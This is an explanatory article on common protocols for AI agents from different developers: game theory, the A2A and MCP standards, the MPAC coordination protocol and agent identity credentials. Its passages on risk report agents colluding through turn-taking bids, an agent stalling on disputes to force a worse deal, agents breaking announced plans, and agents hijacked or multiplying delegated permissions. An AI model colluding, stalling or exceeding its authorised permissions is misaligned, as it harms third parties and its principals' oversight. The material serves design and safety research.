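# Common protocols and institutions among advanced AI systems

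## The problem of getting separately built AI systems to work by common rules

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, such as buying supplies or writing and testing a program. Most of today's agents run on large language models from a few competing developers. Companies and individuals increasingly let these agents deal with one another directly, which requires common rules for how to phrase a request, whom to believe, and what happens when an agent breaks a promise. Some of these rules already exist as technical standards, while others exist only in game theory or in experiments where language models share a machine or play one another for points.

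Suppose two companies, Alder and Brook, jointly lease a cluster of computers. Alder runs a weather forecast overnight that must be ready by five each morning. Brook screens chemical compounds for drug makers, also overnight. The cluster cannot run both jobs at full size at once, so each company has an AI agent, and the two agents divide the machines each night. The agents come from different developers.

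An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Alder is the principal of one agent and Brook is the principal of the other. The agents are heterogeneous systems, meaning that they differ in developer and principal, and probably in design and training too. To divide the cluster they need a protocol, a fixed set of rules for what each may send or do, in what order and in what format. The protocol could be as simple as requiring each agent to request a number of machine-hours by ten in the evening and counting a late request as zero. A standard is a protocol that someone publishes for many parties to adopt. An institution is a lasting set of rules for a group, together with the means of monitoring, enforcing and changing them. Alder and Brook would have an institution if they logged each agent's use of the machines, charged for overruns and met every quarter to revise the charges.

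Mismatched rules can prevent a deal that both sides would have liked. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a licensing agent that offers a discount only after three refusals, dealing with a customer's agent that walks away after two. Shared standards also reduce engineering work. Ten agent systems make 45 possible pairs, so connecting each pair separately takes 45 pieces of code, while a shared protocol takes only ten adapters. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes pair-by-pair coding as the only option until April 2025, when Google announced A2A, an open standard for exchanges between agents from different vendors.

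*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest experiment to the Alder and Brook case. Five coding agents each received a separate programming task, a private deadline and 1,000 credits, and had to bid for time on a single machine. Under the instructions, bids were the main basis for deciding who went first, but agents running on recent frontier models added their own rules, such as standing agreements to alternate or breaking ties by task number. With GLM-5.3, one of the models tested, coalitions formed in 27 per cent of negotiating rounds when the agents kept a memory of earlier rounds, and in none when they did not. Kumar and colleagues use the term "emergent institution" for a rule that agents devise themselves and that outlasts the round in which it arose. This definition is looser than the one above because it does not require enforcement. They did not establish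 whether such rules made the group better or worse off, and they left populations of mixed models, as in the Alder and Brook case, to future work.

### Two games

Two small games show most of what can go wrong between the agents. In each table, the first number is Alder's payoff for the night and the second is Brook's.

Suppose first that each agent can either request only the hours its job needs or pad the request to be safe. The agents then face a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gains by padding when the other requests only what it needs, but when both pad, the scheduler cuts both requests and machines sit idle while jobs wait.

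| | Brook's agent restrains itself | Brook's agent pads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent restrains itself** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder's agent pads** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Brook's agent restrains itself, Alder's gets 3 by padding and 2 by restraint. If Brook's agent pads, Alder's gets 1 by padding and 0 by restraint. Padding is better either way, and the same holds for Brook, so both pad and each company gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Moving from (1,1) to (2,2) would leave both companies better off. It would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (0,3) to (2,2) would not be one, because Brook would lose a point.

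Now suppose that padding is impossible and the only question is whose job runs first. Schedule X puts Alder's job first, and schedule Y puts Brook's first. If the agents follow different schedules, the jobs collide and neither finishes. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. An older name is Battle of the Sexes.

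| | Brook's agent chooses X | Brook's agent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent chooses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alder's agent chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Here (X, X) and (Y, Y) are both equilibria. Each is a Pareto improvement on a collision, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the rule "choose the better outcome for everyone" doesn't help the agents pick between them. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, picking its own favourite schedule with probability 3/5. Alder's agent then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from X and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from Y, so it has no reason to change, and Brook's agent is in the same position. The agents choose the same schedule only 48 per cent of the time, so each company averages 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both agents chose the schedule it likes less.

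The two games call for different remedies. An agent can gain by breaking a promise not to pad, so someone has to check that the promise is kept. Once both agents have settled on X, neither gains by switching, and Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that such agreements largely enforce themselves. The difficulty is reaching one. If the game repeats every night, an agent may accept a few collisions in the hope of pushing the other towards the option it prefers.

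How language models play these games depends a lot on who made them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rates also changed between generations. Google's rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, while those of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent (the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time). The spread matters more than the particular rates, because all of these models now have successors and a textbook game with its payoffs spelled out differs from a negotiation over machines. If Alder's developer ships an upgrade,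 Brook's agent may face a very different counterpart the next night.

Systems from the same developer can also fail to reach the best joint outcome. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports on games between copies of the same model, scored on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in a group of games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

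### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues illustrate it with two copies of GPT-3.5, by now an old model. They trained one to pull right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and the other to pull left, following Indian practice. Either rule works when all drivers share it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

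Hammond and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect this kind of failure to fade as AI systems grew more capable, but later evidence is less encouraging. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal with a lamp at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points, so it is the sensible choice when the lamp has no agreed meaning. Gemini 3 Pro instead lit the lamp to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 read a lit lamp as "dog", and each model's output described its own reading as the usual or natural one. The small model Qwen3-14B removed the wall, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking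 did not. More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, yet the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose to remove the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

The models did better in this game when all their prompts included a short text telling them to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. They then consistently took the sure 5. This is a very modest example of a common rule helping where extra capability did not. The same text made the models do worse in games where they needed to invent a convention as they went along.

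Hayler and colleagues allowed no conversation before play, but Alder's and Brook's agents could talk to each other. If agents have identical preferences, one can announce its move and the rest can follow. But talking is not enough to ensure coordination. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in pairs, agents told each other their plans and then failed to keep to them or to anticipate what their partner would do.

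Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive game that leaves a Pareto improvement unused. A mixed-motive game is one in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash, as in both tables above. This broad definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also the night when both agents pad and the night when their schedules collide, even though neither agent attacks the other.

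Collusion is cooperation that should not happen. Suppose a third company owned the cluster and auctioned its hours. If the two agents took turns bidding low, Alder and Brook would both gain at the owner's expense. Kumar and colleagues note that the standing turn-taking arrangements in their experiment resemble such bid rotation. Whether taking turns is good therefore depends on whom the rules should protect, and it may be impossible to tell that from the agents' messages alone.

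### Why loyal agents are not enough

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, which means making an AI system act according to the values and preferences of its principal. Alder has good reason to want an aligned agent, but the agent's alignment with Alder does not guarantee anything to Brook.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. They prove that solving the control problem completely can leave the cooperation problem as bad as it could be. They measure loss as the gap between the best average payoff the parties could reach and the average they get, divided by the full range from everyone receiving their worst payoff to everyone receiving their best. In the padding game the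 loss is (2 − 1) / (3 − 0), or one third. If the payoffs are changed to (100,100), (0,101), (101,0) and (1,1), padding is still the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, but the loss rises to 99/101, about 98 per cent, even though both agents serve their principals faithfully and make no mistakes. Sourbut and colleagues also show that, in games with many possible actions, the loss can approach 100 per cent even as the agents' preferences become nearly identical.

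Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but came close to it anyway. He also gives a reason to expect more trouble between separately developed agents. Training rewards an agent for reaching agreement with the counterparts it meets there, and developers who work apart have no assurance that their agents will resemble the counterparts in each other's training. Two aligned agents can then fail to strike a bargain because they have different ideas of what is acceptable.

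If Brook asked its developer for an agent that never pads, Brook would get 0 a night instead of 1 against an agent that does pad. A developer loyal to Brook would advise against that request.

Changing the game is more promising. If the two companies agree to deduct 2 points for padding, an agent that pads gets 1 instead of 3 against a modest partner, and −1 instead of 1 against a padding one. Restraint is now the better choice in both cases, and (2,2) becomes the only equilibrium. Any penalty above 1 point has this effect. Each agent remains as selfish on its principal's behalf as before. But the penalty needs outside support, because someone has to measure what each job really used, trace the padded request to Alder or Brook, and have the authority to collect.

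### Infrastructure outside the agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of support "agent infrastructure". The term covers technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that are designed to mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. It excludes the memory and computing power an agent needs just to run. The paper compares agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer by influencing everyone who passes rather than by training individual drivers.

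They give agent infrastructure three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other actors. On the cluster, it would show that a request for 400 machine-hours came from Brook's agent and that Brook answers for it.
- **Shaping interactions** covers the means by which agents deal with others, including communication protocols, devices that enforce commitments, and "oversight layers" through which a person can step in.
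- **Detecting and remedying harm** covers incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's action. If Alder's agent wrongly cancels Brook's job, a rollback restores it.

These tools differ in how many parties have to adopt them before they are useful. Brook can benefit from an oversight layer or a rollback system without anyone else adopting it, but a message protocol is useless to Brook until Alder's agent uses it too. Chan and colleagues expect adoption to be harder between organisations than within one, because separate organisations may already have chosen incompatible protocols.

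For Alder and Brook, a full set of common rules has six parts, and each depends on the ones before it. The first is messaging, since the agents cannot divide anything until each can find the other and read its requests. The second is identity, because Brook's agent needs evidence that a message comes from Alder's agent and that Alder stands behind it. The third is commitment, which makes a promise of restraint believable before the night's work begins. The fourth is bargaining, through which the agents pick one schedule when both X and Y would do. The fifth is enforcement, which includes the usage log, the charge for padding, and someone to hear the dispute when Alder says the log is wrong. The last is rule-making, because the charges will not always fit. If Brook's workload doubles or a third company joins the lease, somebody has to decide who may rewrite the rules and whether the newcomer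 has a vote.

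## How agents find each other and exchange messages

Suppose Alder's forecast is running late, and its agent wants Brook's agent to free 60 machines from two until five in the morning. Alder's agent has to find out where Brook's agent takes requests, put the request in a form Brook's agent can read, and learn what became of it. A2A has rules for all three steps. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong at the level of individual fields.

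### One exchange under A2A

In A2A, the agent that requests work is the client and the agent that takes it on is the server. Alder's agent is the client tonight, but the roles may reverse in a later exchange.

Brook's agent has an agent card, a file that Brook publishes at a fixed place on its web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it takes requests, the versions of A2A it supports and the kind of credentials a caller needs. A2A prescribes no global registry, as Jones and Blount note in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (2026), so Alder's agent must already know Brook's domain or look it up in a directory. The card lists the addresses in order of preference, one for each way of carrying A2A messages over the web, and Alder's agent uses the first address whose method it supports. If it supports none, the exchange ends.

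Brook writes its own card. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the card since Brook signed it, but not that the agent is good at the skills listed.

Alder's agent then sends this message:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "alder-0417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please free 60 machines for our forecast tonight."},
      {"data": {"machines": 60, "from": "02:00", "until": "05:00"}}
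    ]
  }
}
```

The role shows only that the message goes from client to server. Each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. In this message, the text is for the other agent's language model to read, and the data repeats the request in a form that ordinary software can check. Alder's agent sends the message with its credentials and a header giving the A2A version. If it omits the header, the server must assume the older version 0.3.

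Brook's agent can answer a simple question with a message of its own. For anything longer it opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state:

| State | On the cluster |
|---|---|
| Submitted | Brook's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is checking which of Brook's screening runs can wait |
| Input required | It asks whether 50 machines would do |
| Authorization required | It needs access to Alder's storage to move files off the machines |
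| Completed | The machines are free |
| Failed | The cluster's scheduler returned an error |
| Canceled | Alder's agent withdrew the request in time |
| Rejected | Brook's agent decided not to free any machines |

The specification has a ninth value for an unknown state. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final states. If Alder's agent writes to a task in one of those states, it gets an error and has to open a new task to continue.

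Suppose Brook's agent offers 50 machines. Alder's agent accepts in a second message that carries the task's identifier, and the work resumes. When the task is complete, Brook's agent attaches a list of the 50 machines and their hours. The A2A specification calls a task's output an artifact and keeps it separate from the conversation about the work. It also warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may never receive some status messages, and the server isn't required to store them.

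Alder's agent can follow the task by asking at intervals, by keeping a connection open, or by giving Brook's agent a web address to notify. By default, though, the call that sends a message doesn't return until the task finishes or needs something from the client. Ghumare identifies this default as a likely reason that calls time out on long jobs. One passage in the specification requires the call to return immediately, but another makes waiting the default, as does Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data types.

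A refusal is a normal outcome in A2A, while an error means the server couldn't process the request. Alder's agent would get an error for an unsupported version of A2A, a file type Brook's agent can't read, or an attempt to cancel a finished task. Servers should return the same "not found" error for a task that doesn't exist and for one the caller has no right to see. Otherwise, Alder's agent could guess task identifiers and learn about Brook's dealings with other companies.

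Some failures produce no error. If the connection drops just after Alder's agent sends its request, the agent can't tell whether the request arrived. It can resend the message with the same identifier, but A2A allows servers to detect duplicates without requiring it, so Brook's agent might open a second task and free another 60 machines. A cancellation may arrive too late, and A2A has no operation for undoing completed work, so any rollback has to happen outside the protocol.

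Agents may also fail to communicate because they use different versions of the standard. Version 1.0 renamed states and changed how a message marks its parts, so software written for 0.3 can't read the new messages. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* dates the release of the matching JavaScript toolkit to 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. Brook can list addresses for both versions on its card so that older callers can still connect, but this requires maintaining two formats.

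### Agents and tools

Before replying, Brook's agent has to find out what Brook's jobs need. It could do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The cluster's scheduler might offer a tool that takes a date and returns the jobs booked for that night. Unlike this tool, which has a described input and output, an agent on the other end of an A2A exchange can bargain, for example by proposing 50 machines, asking for a favour in return, or refusing.

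Jones and Blount distinguish MCP from A2A by the kind of interaction, regardless of the code behind it. Brook could answer "how many machines are idle now?" through an MCP tool and handle requests to free up machines through A2A, with the same system responding to both.

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 removed the protocol's opening handshake and its sessions. Previously, the handshake settled the protocol version and what each side could do. The server could then issue a session number, which the agent had to repeat in every later request. If a tool ran on many servers, a request failed when it reached one that didn't recognise the session. Each tool call now carries its own protocol version and a description of the client, so any copy of the server can answer it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* sets the old and new requests side by side.

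Some tools still need to keep information between calls. For example, Brook's agent might place a hold on 50 machines and confirm it ten minutes later. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the server gives the agent a reference for the hold, and the agent passes it back as an ordinary argument when it confirms. The tool still stores the hold, but both sides can now see the reference to it.

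The same release deprecated sampling, which lets a tool's server request text from the client's language model. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, such servers should call a model provider directly instead. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the overall change as a move from a two-way protocol with memory to a stateless core. On the whole, this makes MCP less like A2A, where the server keeps track of a task that may run for hours. MCP still supports long-running tasks, but only through an optional extension.

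### What a message means

If Brook's agent writes "we can be off those machines by two", it could be making a forecast, an offer or a promise, and Alder's agent should plan differently in each case. Google Cloud's reference lists everything an A2A message can contain: an identifier, the conversation and task it belongs to, the sender's role, the parts, references to other tasks, extensions, and free-form metadata. No standard field records what kind of statement the message is.

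Earlier designers of agent languages considered this the central problem. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the 1990s, borrowed from speech-act theory, the philosophical study of how people do things by speaking, such as promising or ordering. Every KQML message began with a performative, a word naming the act, such as "tell" or "ask". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later published its own Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) counts 22 such acts in FIPA-ACL, each with formally defined conditions for sending it and a formally defined intended effect.

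FIPA defined these conditions in terms of the agents' minds. An agent could "inform" another of a fact only if it believed the fact and did not believe that the other agent already had a view on it. The intended effect was for the other agent to believe the fact too. So when Alder's agent informs Brook's agent that the forecast needs 400 machine-hours, it complies with the standard only if it believes the figure.

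In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside the agent could check this. If Alder's agent believed 300 hours would be enough, it would have broken the standard, but neither Brook nor an independent tester could have proved that from the messages. Liu considers this the fatal flaw of the early agent languages, and adds that they needed elaborate shared vocabularies and worked poorly with the web.

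The objection applies at least as strongly to agents built on language models. As Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a classical knowledge-based system kept its facts in an explicit store that its developers could read and edit. A developer in the 1990s could therefore look up what such an agent "believed", even if a competitor couldn't. A language model's knowledge is spread over the weights of a neural network, so even Alder may be unable to establish whether its agent believed the figure of 400.

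Singh's alternative was to define a message by the public commitment it creates. A commitment has four parts: the party that owes something, the party it is owed to, a condition, and what is due once the condition holds. An offer from Brook's agent would create this one:

C(Brook, Alder, Alder confirms by 01:00, Brook frees 50 machines by 02:00)

The commitment is conditional when Brook's agent sends the offer. If Alder's agent confirms by one o'clock, Brook owes the machines unconditionally. If the usage log shows 50 free machines at two o'clock, Brook has discharged the commitment, and if it doesn't, Brook has violated it. Anyone who can read the messages and the log can tell whether Brook kept the commitment, without knowing what Brook's agent believed. The definition also allows other orders of events, such as Brook's agent freeing the machines before Alder's agent confirms.

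This approach requires both companies to agree in advance which messages create which commitments, and to trust the same record. They also can't use the record to check some statements, such as a claim by Brook's agent that an hour of computing is worth $900 to Brook. The agent can publicly commit itself to that figure, but the figure may still be false. Recording a promise also doesn't give Brook a reason to keep it.

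A2A includes a small part of what Singh proposed. Its task states are public, and they describe what has happened between the agents rather than what either one believes. "Rejected" means the server has decided not to do the work, but "working" doesn't commit Brook's agent to anything. It sets no deadline and no consequence for giving up, and the agent can move from working to failed without breaking any A2A rule.

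Developers can give messages more precise meanings through extensions, which are optional sets of rules and data fields that an agent declares on its card. Extensions for payments are the most developed. Jones and Blount describe how the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkout, defines an extension for use with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). With this extension, an A2A exchange includes verifiable proof that a payment was authorized, so a seller's agent doesn't have to guess whether a sentence about paying was an order to pay. Alder and Brook could write a similar extension for promises about machines, but until they do, whether a sentence counts as a forecast or a promise depends on how each model reads it.

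Language models are usually good at reading such sentences. This gives them an advantage over KQML agents, which could handle only the vocabulary their designers gave them. But Bădică and colleagues ask how agents that talk in natural language will avoid the misreadings that formal languages were meant to prevent.

An agent can also rely too much on a message it can read. Liu tested one frontier model on 53 questions, in 1,908 trials, in which it received claims from another AI system. When the model saw an incorrect claim before answering and could not check it, it adopted the claim in 54.2 per cent of its answers. This fell to 31.6 per cent when the model had to commit to its own answer before seeing the claim, and to 4.2 per cent when it saw the claim first but had full means of checking it. Liu calls these results exploratory, because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed,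 and the prompts for the first two conditions differed in length. Even so, they suggest that Brook's agent should estimate how many machines it can spare before it reads the opinion of Alder's agent.

### Agents with no common superior

If Brook's agent rejects the request for 60 machines, the A2A task ends. Both companies still want the machines, and no manager has authority over both agents to settle the matter. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a protocol for this situation, the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, dated April 2026.

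The A2A specification describes independent agents working together "as peers", and in Jones and Blount's main example a restaurant's agent orders from outside suppliers. Qian and colleagues therefore overstate A2A's limits when they argue that it assumes a single principal who owns and trusts every agent. But A2A has no standard way to record a dispute over something that both sides can change, and no rule about who may decide the dispute.

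MPAC places a coordinator, a program that receives the session's messages, between the agents. On the cluster, the exchange would go like this:

1. Each agent joins the session, identifies itself and receives a role.
2. Each agent announces what it intends to do before doing it. Alder's agent plans to use machines 1 to 60 from two until five, and Brook's agent plans to use machines 40 to 200 all night.
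3. The coordinator compares the plans, finds that both include machines 40 to 60, and sends out a conflict report that names the agents and the type of conflict.
4. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give its reasons in ordinary language.
5. If they can't settle the conflict, one of them escalates it to an arbiter, who may be a person or another AI system. The coordinator ignores any ruling from a party without the authority to make it.

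The coordinator also stops agents from changing the schedule based on an old version. With each change, an agent sends a digital fingerprint of the version it last read. If Alder's agent submits a change after Brook's agent has updated the schedule, but hasn't read the update, its fingerprint won't match the current schedule and the coordinator rejects the change. Alder's agent must then reread the schedule and try again.

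A session can either let agents act first and report afterwards or require them to wait for permission. Qian and colleagues recommend requiring permission when the agents belong to different organisations.

When nobody resolves a conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed machines and rejects any new change to them. This may favor Brook, because Alder's forecast is useless after five, while Brook's screening could perhaps wait a day. Brook's agent could dispute every report and stall to push Alder's agent into a worse deal. MPAC has a staged procedure for eventually closing frozen conflicts, but it would not help Alder if it took until six.

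The coordinator also reintroduces a limited common superior. It decides the order in which changes take effect and whose messages count. Qian and colleagues assume it follows the rules. Their implementations run it as a single process, so agents must stop changing anything when it fails. Alder and Brook would have to agree on who runs the coordinator before they could use MPAC.

Qian and colleagues list a shared computing cluster among MPAC's intended uses, but none of their seven demonstrations involved one. In one demonstration, two Claude agents worked on the same web application. One planned to fix a security bug and the other planned to remove duplicated code, and both plans involved changing the same two files. When asked separately, both agents chose to let the security fix go first. The second agent then submitted changes based on the old files, so the coordinator rejected them, and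 the agent redid its work on the new version. The same check would catch an outdated change from an agent that departed from its announced plan, as agents did in *CooperBench*.

In the one timed experiment, three Claude agents reviewed connected parts of a program, first one at a time with a human mediating, and then all at once under MPAC.

| | In turn | Under MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
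| Time spent waiting for the model's answers, all agents | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
| Time lost to waiting for each other and to rework, all agents | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

Qian and colleagues credit MPAC with making the work 4.8 times faster, but note that they ran the comparison only once. The larger problem is that the agents began working in parallel at the same time as they gained the protocol, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the speedup came from MPAC. If the 63 seconds of model time in the first run had been divided evenly among three agents working at once, it would have taken about 21 seconds without any protocol. A fair test would compare MPAC with three agents that work in parallel and resolve their conflicts afterwards.

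All three agents also ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and had the same goal of finishing the review. MPAC remains untested between agents from different developers that could gain from delay, as on the cluster.

### Protocols that agents write for themselves

MPAC fixes 21 message types in advance. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Samuele Marro and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, which lets agents work out their own formats instead. The agents begin in natural language, which can express anything but requires a language model to read every message. When the same kind of exchange recurs, one agent proposes a written description of a fixed format. If the other agrees, each side's model writes a short program to handle it. Later messages include a fingerprint of the description so that the receiver can tell which program to run. The agents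 return to natural language when something unusual happens.

After a week of requesting machines in prose, Alder's and Brook's agents might agree on a request format with three fields: machine-hours, earliest start and deadline. Neither would then need a language model to read an ordinary request. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues found that using Agora cost about a fifth as much as using natural language alone.

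The savings depend on repeated use, because the agents must negotiate the format and write the programs before they save anything. A format's usefulness also depends on how well the agents anticipate what they will need to express. If they leave out a field that separates forecasts from promises, their programs will process both in the same way, faster than before and without a model reading the sentence for clues.

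The protocols that came into wide use after Agora were more conservative. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, includes a layer in which agents negotiate the format of their exchanges, but A2A and MCP have a fixed core and optional extensions, which developers normally write before the agents meet. An A2A agent can choose among the extensions listed on another agent's card, each of which has its own identifier. An incompatible new version of an extension must have a new identifier, and agents may not silently fall back to the old version.

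Developers can combine the two approaches. If Alder's and Brook's agents devised a good format for requesting machines, their developers could check it, add the missing field for promises, and publish it as an A2A extension. If Brook then marked the extension as required on its agent's card, the agent would return an error to any caller that didn't support it.

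## How an agent shows who it is and whom it acts for

Brook's agent has received a request to free 60 machines, apparently from Alder. Brook may want to know four things before its agent acts on it:

| Question | Answer tonight | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The copy Alder started at nine this evening | A secret key that only this copy holds |
| Which model runs it? | One version of one developer's model | Alder's word, or a check on the hardware |
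| Who is its principal? | Alder | A credential with Alder's digital signature |
| What has the principal authorised? | Requests for up to 60 machines | The permissions in that credential |

Alder could run twenty copies of the same model with different permissions, so knowing the model isn't enough to determine what a particular copy may do. Chan and colleagues call each copy an agent instance, meaning a model set up for a particular user with its own history, memory and tools. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning which person granted it.

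*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a common pattern in which people give an agent their own password. This makes it hard to tell who the agent is and whom it acts for. If Alder's night manager did this, Brook's log would show the manager as the sender of every request, whether the manager or the agent made it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

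### A credential for one night

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program act for someone within limits, without that person's password. Alder could use it by running an authorization server, a program that keeps track of what each of its agents may do. Alder's agent proves its identity to this server and asks for permission to request machines from Brook. If Alder's policy allows it, the server issues a token, a small signed file with these contents:

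- the principal (Alder) and the agent (this copy);
- the only party that should accept the token (Brook's agent);
- the permission (to request up to 60 machines);
- the expiry time (1:30 in the morning).

The agent presents the token with its request. An ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever holds it, and NIST notes that developers often leave tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an addition to OAuth, makes a stolen token much less useful. The server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key, which a thief who copies only the token can't do.

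Brook then checks Alder's signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the permission. Ordinary software can run these checks before the request reaches a language model, so a request for 61 machines fails however persuasive its wording. But Brook must already have decided to trust Alder's server. Two companies that share a lease can agree on that trust in their contract, while companies with no prior relationship need an introduction from someone both trust.

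The token expires automatically at 1:30. Cancelling it early, called revocation, is harder. Suppose Alder discovers at 12:40 that someone has hijacked its agent. If Brook checks only the token itself, it will accept the hijacker's requests for another 50 minutes. Brook could check every token with Alder's server, but this adds delay and blocks all requests if the server fails. Alternatively, Alder could issue five-minute tokens and stop renewing them when it discovers a hijacking, so the agent would lose access within five minutes. Neither method recovers machines that Brook has already freed.

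A person could approve every request instead. NIST warns against relying heavily on this, because people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without thinking. Alder would then have a record of human approval for decisions that no one had carefully considered.

### When an agent delegates to a second agent

Suppose Alder's agent hires a scheduling agent from a third company, Cole, to choose machines and request them from Brook. If Alder's agent hands over its token and private key, Cole's agent gets every permission in the token. Brook also can't tell the two agents apart, so if one of them requests the wrong machines, Brook's log won't show which one it was.

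Alder's server could instead exchange the token for a narrower one. The new token would record that Cole's agent acts for Alder's agent, which acts for Alder, and would allow a request for only 20 machines. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, OAuth can support a single step like this, in which one party acts for another. But when agent A delegates to B and B calls C, the record of who is acting, who is accountable and what they may do can fragment.

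An agent that passes its permission to several helpers can multiply the amount it was allowed to request. If Alder's agent passes its 60-machine permission to three helpers, each can present a valid token and request 60 machines. Brook then frees 180 machines, even though it checks every token correctly. To keep to Alder's limit, either Alder's agent must divide the 60 machines among its helpers, or Brook must count all requests made under the original permission toward the same limit.

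Revocation also has to apply to every later delegation in the chain. If Alder cancels its agent's token, the tokens for Cole's agent and any helpers should stop working, including any that Cole issued without telling Alder. NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity*, an article about a draft specification for agent identity, lists three facts the identity system has to preserve: who authorised the delegation, what it permits, and when it ends. This is harder across companies, because each company runs its own server and sees only part of the chain.

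### What exists and what is still a proposal

Alder and Brook could build the single-step version today. NIST lists OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, among the tools companies can already use. The longer chain depends on unfinished work, much of it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body behind many of the internet's basic protocols.

| Work | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
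|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited permission to act for someone | In use |
| SPIFFE | An identity for each running program | In use |
| DPoP | Tying a token to its holder's key | Available now |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions, such as 60 machines until five | Available now |
| WIMSE | Identities for programs that work across several systems | In development at the IETF |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying permissions along a chain and narrowing them | In development at the IETF |
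| AUDIT | Tracing delegation and interactions between agents | Exploratory session at the IETF |
| FIDO agent authenticators | Tying a consumer's agent to its user | Early work at the FIDO Alliance |

The IETF held a "birds of a feather" session on AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Participants often use such sessions to decide whether a problem deserves a working group. Flanagan reports that participants in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed a more basic problem: OAuth's identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Drake has proposed a registry of agent identities in a draft he submitted to the IETF as an individual, but such drafts have no standing as standards.

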